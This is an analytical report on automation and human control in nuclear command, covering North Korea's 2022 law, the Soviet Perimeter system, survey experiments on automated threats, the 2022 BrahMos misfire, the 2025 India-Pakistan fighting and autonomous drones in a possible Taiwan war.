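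No known source shows that North Korea uses AI to trigger nuclear launches. At the ruling party's congress in February 2026, Kim called for AI to be developed for national defence, but the published accounts do not connect this with nuclear command. A device that triggered retaliation automatically would not need AI. It could be a timer that sent a stored launch order unless Kim reset it, which engineers could have built in the 1950s.

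Prepared orders fit the 2022 law best of the three readings, and the 2026 constitution has made delegation more plausible than it was. The two could also be combined, with a small group deciding whether to release an order that Kim had written.

### Perimeter and the officer in the bunker

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for the same purpose, officially called Perimeter and also known as "Dead Hand". *Delegating Destruction* (2026), by Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, summarises how it worked. Somebody first had to activate the system, which then used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect a nuclear attack. If the sensors indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it did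 not, it passed launch authority to a relatively junior official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

Perimeter determined which official had the authority to launch, but that official still had to decide whether to do so. He would have known little about what had happened outside, and his orders and training would have pointed towards launching, but he could have refused. Perimeter's sensors also had to detect an explosion that had already happened, a safeguard against false warnings that is missing from launch on warning.

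The North Korean law requires less before a strike may follow.

| | Perimeter | North Korea's 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Nuclear explosion on Soviet territory | Any attack by "hostile forces" |
| Condition of the leadership | No communications link | Command system "in danger" |
| What happens next | An official in a bunker receives launch authority | A strike under a plan "decided in advance" |
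| Last person who could stop it | The official in the bunker | Not specified |

Perimeter could have launched by mistake only if it was switched on, its different kinds of sensors all falsely detected a nuclear explosion, and its link to Moscow was broken. An earthquake might have disturbed the ground sensors, but it would not have produced radiation. Under the wording of the North Korean law, a single conventional missile strike on a command bunker could be enough to trigger a nuclear launch.

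Perimeter may still be active in some form. Schwartz and Horowitz, writing in January 2026, found public commitments to keep human control of nuclear weapons from the United States, China, Britain and France, but found none from Russia. Russia's general endorsement of the principle would be compatible with Perimeter as they describe it, because a person makes the final decision. But the endorsement would not show whether that person has the information to decide well.

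### Deterrence and the last chance to catch an error

Automatic retaliation is meant to convince attackers that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear response. If they believe this, he is safer and does not have to launch early for fear of losing the chance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the 2022 provision as a message of this kind to South Korea and the United States, which have simulated strikes on the leadership in joint exercises. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect the temptation to automate to be strongest in states that fear such a strike and in states that are losing a conventional war.

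However, 38 North points out that a prepared order may do little to deter enemies who doubt it would get through in wartime. Kim would then again be under pressure to use his weapons before he lost them.

Automatic retaliation can remove the person who might notice a mistake. Petrov in 1983 and the American officers in 1979 and 1980 received false warnings and had a little time to doubt them. Someone with orders to launch "immediately" when communications fail has to decide whether a bomb, a power cut or a software fault caused the failure, and the law does not encourage them to find out.

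Automatic retaliation can also raise the overall risk of nuclear war even when it works as a deterrent. The yearly chance of nuclear use from this cause is

chance of an attack on the leadership × chance of a nuclear reply + chance of a false trigger that nobody stops

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on Kim is 2 per cent a year, and that his forces would have a 40 per cent chance of replying with nuclear weapons if they had to wait for his order. The annual chance of nuclear use is then 0.8 per cent. Suppose also that automatic retaliation raises the chance of a reply to 90 per cent and deters half of the attacks. Kim is then half as likely to be attacked, but the chance of nuclear use rises to 0.9 per cent, before counting any false triggers. If automatic retaliation deterred three-quarters of the attacks, the chance would fall to 0.45 per cent, and the total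 risk would be lower than before as long as false triggers added less than 0.35 percentage points. Kim could therefore reasonably want such a system even if it made everyone else less safe.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Out of the Loop* that leaders' threats of nuclear war are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite the leaders' own destruction. A leader who hands the decision to a computer can no longer back down out of fear, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Nobody can observe how governments react to a real automated threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory with surveys. They circulated the results in 2025 and published the final version in January 2026.

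They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version they have also confirmed that the system is switched on.

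The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the two public studies, each person read one randomly assigned version. The first study included a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second dropped it because a real system might include an override. For the third study, the polling company YouGov recruited Members of Parliament. Because there were so few, each read both versions in random order. The results below compare the automated threat with the one Putin controls.

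| Participants | Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
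| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Puzzlingly, the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved and preferred to avoid the worst outcome, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact, and the result comes from a small sample. Automation also did not persuade most people. In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of the public still supported defying Russia, depending on the version.

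Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automated threats to backfire by making the public more hostile. In the first study, they found no significant increase in how threatening people considered Russia or in support for military spending. People already felt so threatened by Putin's ordinary nuclear threat that there was little room for an increase. This removes one reason a government might have not to automate its threats.

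The results bear on North Korea only indirectly. In the survey, Russia makes its threat to protect an invasion, and the doubt is whether Putin would be willing to carry out the threat. If an enemy had just attacked Kim's bunker, few people would doubt his willingness to retaliate. The doubt would be whether his order could still reach the launchers, and automation would address this different problem by making a retaliatory launch more physically likely. South Korean and American officers, who have studied the North for decades, might also react differently from British voters.

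The other difference is that participants learned from a trusted source that the system was real. In practice, as Schwartz and Horowitz say, no state is likely to show its source code to an enemy, and any state that benefits from being thought to have an automatic system has a reason to bluff. North Korea may have got some of that benefit in 2022 just by publishing a law that included the word "automatically". Even a bluff could be dangerous, because South Korean planners would have to prepare as if the system were real.

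### South Korea's plans to strike first and to strike the leadership

Alongside American nuclear protection, South Korea relies on a three-part conventional strategy. The "Kill Chain" is a plan to find North Korean missiles and destroy them when a launch appears imminent. Missile defences would try to intercept any that were launched. Under "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation", South Korea would answer an attack with precise strikes on the North's leaders and command posts.

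Since October 2024, a single Strategic Command has controlled South Korea's main conventional strike weapons, including its Hyunmoo ballistic missiles. It also works with American forces on combining American nuclear weapons with South Korean conventional ones. The two militaries practised this in the Iron Mace exercise from 29 September to 2 October 2026. A senior North Korean official called the exercise a rehearsal for nuclear war and said it showed the need to strengthen the North's nuclear forces faster, according to *North Korea says US-South Korea nuclear drill shows need for stronger nuclear deterrent* (2026).

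The Kill Chain depends on finding trucks that can leave a tunnel, fire and hide again. South Korea has five military reconnaissance satellites for this, four with radar that works at night and through cloud. Its defence ministry also wants AI to help with surveillance. Software can compare each new radar image with earlier ones and mark whatever has moved, so analysts do not have to search every valley themselves. It could also rank the marked objects by how likely they are to be launchers, and match each with a missile that could hit it in time. It is not publicly known how much of this work software already does in South Korea.

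An object that this kind of software misidentified would look to the operator like any other target. The software might classify a decoy as a launcher, or a drill as preparations to fire. North Korea's exercises make the second error more likely, since the first steps of a simulated launch and a real one can look the same from orbit. The 600-millimetre launchers add further uncertainty because they also fire conventional rounds.

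Supporters of the strategy can reply that it gives Kim a strong reason not to start a war, and that a country within range of dozens of nuclear weapons cannot be expected to wait for the first one to land. But the threat to Kim's command is also the reason North Korea gives for automatic retaliation. The Institute for the Study of War links Article 89 directly to the Kill Chain and the retaliation plan, and adds that launchers hidden in remote areas may lose contact with central command as a crisis escalates. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in 2025, has tried to lower tensions.

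### A crisis in minutes

Each side's plan takes time away from the other. South Korea can stop a launch only if its missile arrives before the North Korean crew has finished preparing:

time for South Korea to decide = North Korean preparation time − detection and identification − flight time of the South Korean missile

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the flight time. Five minutes is a reasonable allowance for a ballistic missile to fly between Seoul and Pyongyang, including its powered ascent and a margin. Suppose soldiers have died in a border clash and Kim has ordered his launchers out of their shelters.

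| Stage | Preparation | Detection and identification | Flight | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean crews load in the open | 20 min | 6 min | 5 min | 9 min |
| Crews load inside the shelters to avoid a strike | 12 min | 6 min | 5 min | 1 min |
| South Korea uses software to speed up the search | 12 min | 2 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Crews stay in the field with loaded launchers | 7 min | 2 min | 5 min | 0 min |

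In the third row, AI restores four of the eight minutes South Korea's commanders had lost, but analysts spend less time checking each target. North Korea's next move eliminates the remaining time. To strike before a launch, South Korea must then act on an earlier and weaker sign, such as launchers moving into firing positions, or authorise its officers in advance.

Kim also has little time to decide. A South Korean missile is in the air for five minutes. If his radars need one minute to detect it, his officers another to report it and his headquarters two to send an order, he has one minute left. He can gain time only by deciding earlier or by letting others decide, so he tells the nuclear command organisation to be ready to act without him. South Korean intelligence picks up signs of this but cannot tell what he has authorised. Seoul now has to fear a launch that Kim has not ordered, which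 makes a strike on the launchers more urgent and a strike on Kim less useful, though a South Korean commander might still hope to kill him before he delegates authority.

Then the software marks a launcher that appears to be minutes from firing, but its crew is rehearsing with a conventional round. A South Korean officer approves the strike, and the missiles destroy the launcher and a nearby communications post that carried both conventional and nuclear orders. Kim is alive in a bunker, but the command organisation cannot reach him. An attack by hostile forces has endangered the command system, so the condition in the 2022 law has arguably been met, although nobody has used a nuclear weapon or tried to kill Kim.

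The outcome depends on what "automatically" means. If a machine decides, it launches the rockets when it detects the broken link. If officers hold an order that Kim signed the day before, they can still hesitate, but they have no authority to do so and would risk their lives if he survived and called it disobedience. If he has delegated the decision itself, the members of the command organisation may lawfully wait for a messenger on a motorcycle, who could perhaps find out in twenty minutes that Kim is alive. Until then, they would have no information from him and would expect the next incoming missile to be aimed at them.

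## India and Pakistan: a misfired missile and the conflict of 2025

In the imagined Korean crisis, one government has to guess what a mistaken strike means. Pakistan had to make a real guess of this kind on 9 March 2022, when an Indian crew accidentally launched a cruise missile that came down in Pakistani Punjab. The incident did not lead to fighting, partly because the two countries were at peace. In May 2025 India deliberately fired missiles of the same type at Pakistan, and Pakistani officers had to judge them in far less time and under far less calm conditions.

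### The missile that came down near Mian Channu

*Flying Under The Radar* (2022), from the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the missile's flight from official statements. At 18:43:43 Pakistani time, Pakistan's air force radar picked up a fast object near Sirsa, about 104 kilometres inside India. It flew south-west for 70 to 80 kilometres, at two and a half to three times the speed of sound according to Pakistan, then turned north-west. It crossed the border at 18:46:45 and hit the ground near Mian Channu less than four minutes later. It damaged some property but injured nobody, and Pakistani officials described it as "certainly unarmed". Its speed, range and debris fit the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia.

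Indian officials dispute the start of this track, saying the missile took off near the Ambala air base, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected it. FAS thinks they are probably right, because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. If so, at the speed Pakistan announced, the missile would have flown for three or four minutes before Pakistan detected it on radar.

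On that account, India had about ten minutes between launch and impact to warn Pakistan. The heads of military operations in the two countries have a hotline, but Pakistani officials say India did not use it. India's defence ministry made its first public statement two days later, on 11 March. It blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", as DW (2022) reported. On 15 March, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh told parliament that the missile system was very reliable and that a formal inquiry would determine the cause, according to Rediff (2022).

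Pakistan meanwhile acted on the information it had. Its air defence centre stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. Defence sources said the bases stayed on alert until the afternoon of 14 March, three days after India had admitted the mistake.

CASSTT, a Pakistani think tank, argues that India's silence broke a 1991 agreement on airspace violations. Bukhari and Javed, in *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, quote the relevant article, which requires the side at fault to investigate promptly and to inform the other air force of the results "without delay, through diplomatic channels". That wording suits an aircraft that has strayed over the border better than a missile, because investigators cannot report results while the missile is still in the air. The article as quoted does not clearly require the side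 at fault to contact the other before it has results.

### A cable, a warning light and three officers

On 23 August 2022 the Indian Air Force announced that three officers had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures. Kadidal (2022) reported their dismissal. Further details became public only because one of the officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court.

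In its reply to the court, quoted by The Economic Times, the air force attributed the launch to "combat connectors" that the crew had left plugged into the junction box. The crew should have unplugged the connectors of every missile on the launcher before a convoy was due to move as part of an inspection. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) quotes a further passage, in which the air force says that the crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the commander of the "Mobile Autonomous Launcher" from launching. "Autonomous" here means that the launcher, a truck, can operate independently of other vehicles, not that it chooses targets.

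Sharma gives a different account. He says the written procedure did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles after a check, and that his commanding officer changed the planned exercise without telling him. He also accused two other officers of overriding safety messages on the screen and ignoring a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force called his allegations against the more senior of the two baseless.

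If Sharma is right about the warnings, the software correctly identified the danger and people dismissed it, which is the opposite of automation bias. A person was fully in the loop, and a simple interlock that blocked any launch during an inspection would have been safer than that person's judgement. Indian defence sources told reporters that a launch also required someone to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter codes, so the missed cable does not fully explain the launch. FAS adds that India had a commercial reason to attribute the launch to human error rather than a technical fault, because it had just agreed to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million.

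Pakistan rejected the findings as inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry. In March 2023, the Indian government's lawyer told judges that the incident "could have led to a situation of war," according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

### What an automatic response would have had to go on

Pakistani officials said their air force did not try to shoot the missile down because the measures for peacetime differ from those for war. They have not published the officers' reasoning in detail. But anyone in the operations centre would have known that there was no crisis with India that week, and that a lone missile heading for a provincial town was an unlikely way to start a war. Petrov reasoned similarly about five American missiles in 1983.

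An automatic system would have had little to go on except the radar track, which showed a supersonic object turning towards Pakistan. India had not issued the notice to pilots that normally precedes a missile test. These facts fit an attack at least as well as an accident. No sensor could have settled the most important question, which was whether the missile carried a warhead. The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure* points out that detection systems can hardly determine this for an incoming missile.

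The track also probably began too late, and Pakistan's figures do not quite agree with each other. The missile covered 124 kilometres inside Pakistan in about 3 minutes 46 seconds, an average of roughly 550 metres per second. That is less than twice the speed of sound and well below the announced speed. The missile may have slowed as it ran out of fuel, or the measurements may have been off. Any errors in the track would have affected software that used the speed to identify the weapon or the launch point to guess who had fired it.

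The designer of an automatic response would have had to decide in advance which event should trigger it. A system triggered by an approaching supersonic missile would have retaliated for an accident, while one that waited for an explosion would have done nothing because the missile had no warhead. The designer could have added separate settings for peace and war, but a person would still have had to choose between them, and that may be the hardest judgement to make in a crisis.

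Human judgement added to the tension as well as easing it. India's silence gave Pakistani commanders a reason to raise the alert, and they kept the bases on alert long after the wreckage had shown that the missile was harmless. FAS thinks the same accident could have been very dangerous during the 2019 crisis, when Indian aircraft bombed Pakistani territory.

Sources also disagree over whether Pakistan had to consider a nuclear warhead. *Crisis by Confusion*, from CISS, another Pakistani think tank, treats the BrahMos as able to carry one. US Air Force intelligence lists it as conventional, and FAS finds no public evidence that it has a nuclear role. A Pakistani officer with a few minutes to decide would act on what Pakistan's military believes, whichever view is correct.

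### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of being behind the attack. Pakistan denied this and called it a "false flag" operation, meaning one staged by India. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure, and four days of fighting followed.

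The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reports that for the first time India used cruise missiles against Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and each side used drones to cause damage to the other. Clary finds no evidence that a crewed aircraft entered the other side's airspace. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died. Many details remain in dispute, including how many Indian aircraft Pakistan shot down on 7 May. Pakistan claims six, and Clary finds evidence for up to four.

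Some of the drones were loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Pakistan's military said it had shot down Israeli-made Harops, which can home in on radar signals on their own or follow an operator's directions. The Harop would be an autonomous weapon only in the first mode, and the wreckage does not show which mode the Indian crews used. Such weapons matter for nuclear decisions because they attack radars, and a country that loses its radars during a missile exchange has less information for judging the next alarm.

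The most dangerous strike may have been the one on Nur Khan air base near Islamabad on 10 May. A senior Indian officer said it had hit an operations command centre. In a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, a Pakistani official who visited the base described damage to two roofs and to the hangar of a refuelling plane. The base is just over a mile from the headquarters of the military body that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar said the attack left Pakistan "no option but to retaliate".

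This fits what McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, calls inadvertent escalation, in which one side crosses a line it did not know the other had drawn. India may have chosen the base because of the aircraft and command centre there, but Pakistani officers had to consider whether India was trying to cut their nuclear forces off from their leaders. By a Pakistani adviser's account, they had 30 to 45 seconds to assess each incoming BrahMos.

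### A meeting that may never have been called

Early on 10 May Pakistan's military said that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. Nukta's *Pakistan summons top nuclear body amid escalation with India* quoted an analyst who considered the move a "soft nuclear signal". Hours later Defence Minister Khawaja Asif said on television that the authority had not met and had no meeting scheduled, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Pakistan minister denies nuclear body meeting after offensive launched on India* (2025). In the same interview, part of which The Sun Malaysia carried, he called the nuclear option "a very distant possibility".

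In *Stability under Pressure*, which gives a Pakistani view of the conflict, Akhtar (2026) says that the National Command Authority (NCA) did not meet and that this was deliberate restraint. An Indian official might still have seen the announcement of a meeting as a threat. In 2019 a Pakistani military spokesman had pointedly told reporters, "I hope you know what the NCA means and what it constitutes." Such an announcement can work as a threat even if no meeting takes place, and the denial then allows the government to step back. Alternatively, the army and the minister may have had different information.

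Software that monitored news and official statements for signs of nuclear preparation would have found two contradictory reports from the same government within hours. It could have flagged the contradiction, but interpreting it would have required someone to know how Pakistan's army and civilian ministers deal with each other, and perhaps to ask them about it.

Fabricated material complicated such judgements. Akhtar writes that AI-aided disinformation, including deepfakes, made it harder to verify events, and she mentions claims of attacks on nuclear-related sites. AI thus affected the leaders' decisions without being part of any command system.

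Claims that AI helped choose targets are harder to assess. Indian officers have since said that it merged intelligence and identified targets, and India's government has praised Akashteer, an automated network that combines radar data to direct the army's air defences. India benefits from these claims, and neither country has published enough to show whether a person merely approved any target that software proposed.

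The two heads of military operations used their hotline to agree on a ceasefire on the evening of 10 May, after intense American diplomacy. India reportedly did not use the hotline after the 2022 misfire, but it worked in 2025, when both governments wanted to stop fighting.

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from both countries. She concludes that both sides took greater risks with conventional weapons because they thought they could control the escalation and had little incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The interviews took place after the crisis had ended well, which may have made it seem more controllable than it was. In Clary's less reassuring account, both governments tried to calibrate their attacks, but each was sometimes surprised by what the other did.

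### Pakistan's new rocket force

Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on 12 May 2025 that India would answer terrorist attacks on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would not distinguish between terrorists and governments that support them. Akhtar reads the announcement as an attempt to normalize strikes on Pakistan. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for its conventional missiles, including the Fatah series it had used in May.

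Akhtar expects the new command to give leaders more options short of nuclear weapons and to separate nuclear and conventional forces more clearly. A separate command could well reduce mistakes inside Pakistan, because a crew that handles only conventional missiles cannot confuse conventional orders or warheads with nuclear ones. But an Indian officer who sees a launch on radar cannot see which headquarters ordered it, so the separation would help him only if the two forces also used different missiles and bases, and if India believed that they did.

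More conventional missiles also mean more launches to interpret in the next conflict. A ballistic missile takes only five to ten minutes to fly between the two countries. Akhtar warns that AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous systems will leave even less time for deliberation, and that false positives could cause premature escalation.

### Who holds the weapons

India's official statement of 2003, which Saalman summarises, remains the main public source on its nuclear command. The Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, is the only body that can authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its orders, and a Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. The government also approved "alternative chains of command" for retaliation in case an attack killed or isolated the leaders, but it has not said who is in them.

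In Pakistan, the order to use nuclear weapons would come from the National Command Authority, a body of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister. Outsiders do not know how it would reach a decision in a few minutes, how much weight the army's view would carry, or who could act if its members were out of reach. This uncertainty matters more than it would in India, because Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first and might have to decide during a conventional war, with its communications already under attack.

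SIPRI's estimates for January 2025, which Akhtar reproduces, show India and Pakistan keeping all their warheads in storage, with none deployed. Storing warheads apart from missiles is a strong form of human control because several groups of people have to receive an order, open a store, move a warhead and fit it before anyone can launch, and any of them may notice that something is wrong.

India appears to be giving up part of this safeguard. It increasingly keeps missiles in sealed canisters, in which the warhead can stay attached permanently. FAS cites interviews in which former senior officials reportedly said that some weapons meant for use against Pakistan could be ready "within seconds or minutes" in a crisis. These reports conflict with the SIPRI figures if they describe everyday practice, but both could be true if India attaches the warheads only when tension rises.

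Dispersal has a similar effect in Pakistan, which relies heavily on missiles carried by trucks. In a crisis, its commanders would want to send the trucks out of their garrisons before India could strike them. If the warheads went too, a small crew in the field would have a complete weapon, and control would depend on codes, radios and discipline. Pakistan's "tactical" weapons make it harder to decide whether to send the warheads, because short-range missiles have to be near the front to be useful.

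A submarine on patrol is useful for retaliation only if its missiles already carry their warheads, so the crew has everything it needs to fire them except the authority. The crew may also receive messages slowly and be unable to ask questions without revealing the submarine's position. India announced in 2018 that its submarine Arihant had completed its first deterrence patrol, but did not disclose what was on board. Pakistan has no nuclear-powered submarine, and its Babur-3 submarine-launched cruise missile is still in development, according to Akhtar.

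By the air force's account, the BrahMos accident involved a failure of physical separation, because a cable that should have been unplugged was left connected, and the crew did not prevent the launch. Nuclear weapons have stricter rules and different custodians, so the accident does not show how likely an unauthorised nuclear launch is. But sealed canisters and submarines remove a physical separation by design, so safety depends more on people who may be tired, confused or badly briefed.

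### Two promises about the decision

India had long avoided discussing the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Saalman notes that a 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear" and that Indian diplomats refused to talk to her about it. On 24 February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri addressed the subject at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva.

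Two versions of his sentence are in circulation. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", and IANS's *India warns of rising global risks as arms control frameworks weaken* (2026) paraphrases him similarly. The official text published by India (2026) is narrower: "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". It covers only the order to use the weapons, while "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include raising an alert or sending launchers out of their garrisons. The official text is the safer guide to what India has promised.

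Misri also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises questions", though he did not list them. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, sees the promise as a natural result of a doctrine built on deliberate political decisions. However, India had abstained on a United Nations resolution on the subject nearly three months before making the promise.

In a submission to the United Nations on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". Pakistan thus supported the principle but did not quite promise to apply it to its own forces. The NPT's definition of "nuclear-weapon states" also does not cover Pakistan.

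Neither statement mentions warning or advice. Like the Lima sentence, both would allow software to assess an alarm and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the final order. Pakistan has gone slightly further by endorsing the Seoul summit's non-binding 2024 document, which calls for human involvement in actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision. India has not endorsed it.

There is little public evidence of AI in either country's nuclear forces. Saalman found that an Indian defence laboratory uses AI in producing Agni and Prithvi missiles, some of which carry nuclear warheads. India's Rafale jets, which she counts among its nuclear-capable aircraft, can use AI to process reconnaissance images. The navy is also thought to be adding AI to systems that monitor machinery on ships, including nuclear-powered ones. None of these uses would put software between a warning and the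 Political Council. Even less information is available about Pakistan.

On 16 May 2025, six days after the ceasefire, India submitted a paper on autonomous weapons to United Nations talks. It described human judgement as essential, but wanted any rules to exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use that a person controls or supervises. Such rules would probably not have applied to most of the drones that had crossed the border during the conflict.

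Neither country's promises would cover the strike on Nur Khan either. A person presumably approved it, but if software had picked the base from a list of targets without marking the nuclear headquarters nearby, India would have broken no commitment. Sethi proposes banning cyberattacks on nuclear command and on the channels that governments use in a crisis, which would at least protect the hotline the two sides used to stop the fighting. A ban on missile strikes near nuclear headquarters would be harder to agree on, because Pakistan would first have to tell India where all its headquarters are.

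## Autonomous weapons in a war over Taiwan

A person presumably approved the Indian strike on Nur Khan air base, but in a war over Taiwan, software might choose some of the targets. China claims the self-governing island and has never ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether it would defend the island. All three are acquiring uncrewed aircraft and vessels. Nearly all of these machines carry conventional explosives or only sensors, so promises of human control over nuclear weapons do not cover them. They could still lead to a nuclear decision that nobody planned, by destroying launchers that carry nuclear warheads, threatening the submarines a state relies on for retaliation, or fighting faster than political leaders can follow.

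### What the three sides are building

In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, said he wanted to use drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" and make life miserable for Chinese forces for a month while he assembled everything else. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026), an Atlantic Council report on submarine drones, quotes the remark and argues that undersea drones could play a critical role alongside flying ones.

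On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply drones and robots to all the armed forces. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, for space, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Congress still has to pass legislation before the new command can exist, and the Pentagon is aiming for 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In the meantime, a team called Project Agincourt is to bring drone operators and manufacturers together so that designs change faster.

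The US Autonomous Warfare Command would have its own budget, staff and power to buy equipment, but it would support the regional commands, according to the Pentagon memorandum summarised in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026). In a war over Taiwan, Indo-Pacific Command would therefore still decide how to use the drones and how much to leave to their software, within the limits set by the president and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy.

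For China, Saalman lists the GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft, the JARI uncrewed surface vessel and several underwater vehicles. China also displayed very large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Taiwan's defence ministry invited bids in July 2025 for nearly 50,000 drones, with delivery by 2027. In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of about $40 billion, partly for drones and AI, but the opposition-controlled legislature at first blocked it.

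### Steering and choosing a target

Many of these machines can steer themselves, but steering is different from choosing what to attack. A boat that avoids other ships on its way to a point an officer has marked is autonomous only in its navigation. A drone does more by itself if it locks on to a ship its operator has picked and keeps following it after jamming cuts the radio link, but a person still chose the ship. An autonomous weapon gets only a general instruction, such as to attack any missile launcher in a certain valley during the next two hours, and then selects the launcher itself.

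Public descriptions of Chinese and American drones often make clear that the drones can navigate on their own, but not whether they can also select targets. That ability may depend on a software setting that a rival cannot see.

It is hard to keep a person involved at all underwater, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater and a drone that comes up to transmit may give away its position. The drones that Garlauskas describes would rely on plans loaded before departure and on programmed actions. An operator can load a harbour's coordinates, but ships move, so a submerged drone sent to sink them has to recognise them without help.

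Harvard's Belfer Center estimates that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence are at least five years from being ready. It compares them to self-driving cars, whose developers underestimated how hard it would be to put them on the road. Rapid progress in AI could shorten that time, though armed forces would still have to test the weapons against jamming, bad weather and an enemy trying to fool them.

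### Drones that find mobile launchers

A missile launcher on a truck survives by moving before a weapon arrives. If it travels at speed v, and the attacker needs time t between spotting it and hitting it, the launcher can be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π(vt)²

A launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres if a strike arrives 30 minutes after the launcher is detected. Cutting the delay to 10 minutes shrinks that area to about 140 square kilometres. Software can save minutes by checking satellite images as they arrive, and using a drone that is already overhead saves most of a missile's flight time. If the drone can recognise launchers by itself, jamming its radio link will not stop it.

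The danger comes from launchers such as the DF-26's, which can carry either conventional or nuclear missiles. If autonomous drones destroyed one carrying a nuclear missile, Beijing would know that it had lost a nuclear weapon, but would not know that the drones, rather than an American, had chosen the target. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to disperse their remaining missiles, arm them or fire them.

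Some of the technology is already in use. The American Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, has passed dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukraine, according to Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). The Pentagon also confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" to speed up targeting in its war with Iran, where it struck more than 13,000 targets. This is good evidence that software can sort images on a huge scale, but weaker evidence that it can find well-hidden trucks in a country with strong air defences. In the Gulf War of 1991, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks and could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

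Chinese sceptics point out that limited range is an obstacle for small drones. A DF-26 crew could threaten Guam from as much as 1,000 kilometres inland. An attacker would need large drones to reach the crew, or missiles that release small drones nearby.

A study by the research organisation RAND, described in ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won*, predicts that AI will also help the side that is hiding. It proposes "fog of war machines", software that would direct swarms of autonomous decoys to confuse an enemy's sensors. If China fielded four convincing decoys for every launcher, an attacker who could not tell them apart would waste four weapons in five. But decoys would do less to keep the peace than to protect the launchers, because Chinese commanders would see five attacks on their missile force instead of one.

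The best counter-argument is that a person would have to authorise the hunt, and bombing mainland China would be one of the most serious decisions an American president could make. A wargame report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes 15 games of a 2028 war between the United States and China, with nuclear weapons available, which varied how far the American side was permitted to strike the mainland. Refusing permission would close off this route almost completely, but a president who granted it might still know nothing about individual launchers. A general permission to attack missile forces would leave the drone to make the dangerous choice of which launchers to strike.

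Better surveillance could also be reassuring, a hope expressed in the Tsinghua report. An American president who could see that China's launchers were still in their garrisons would have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

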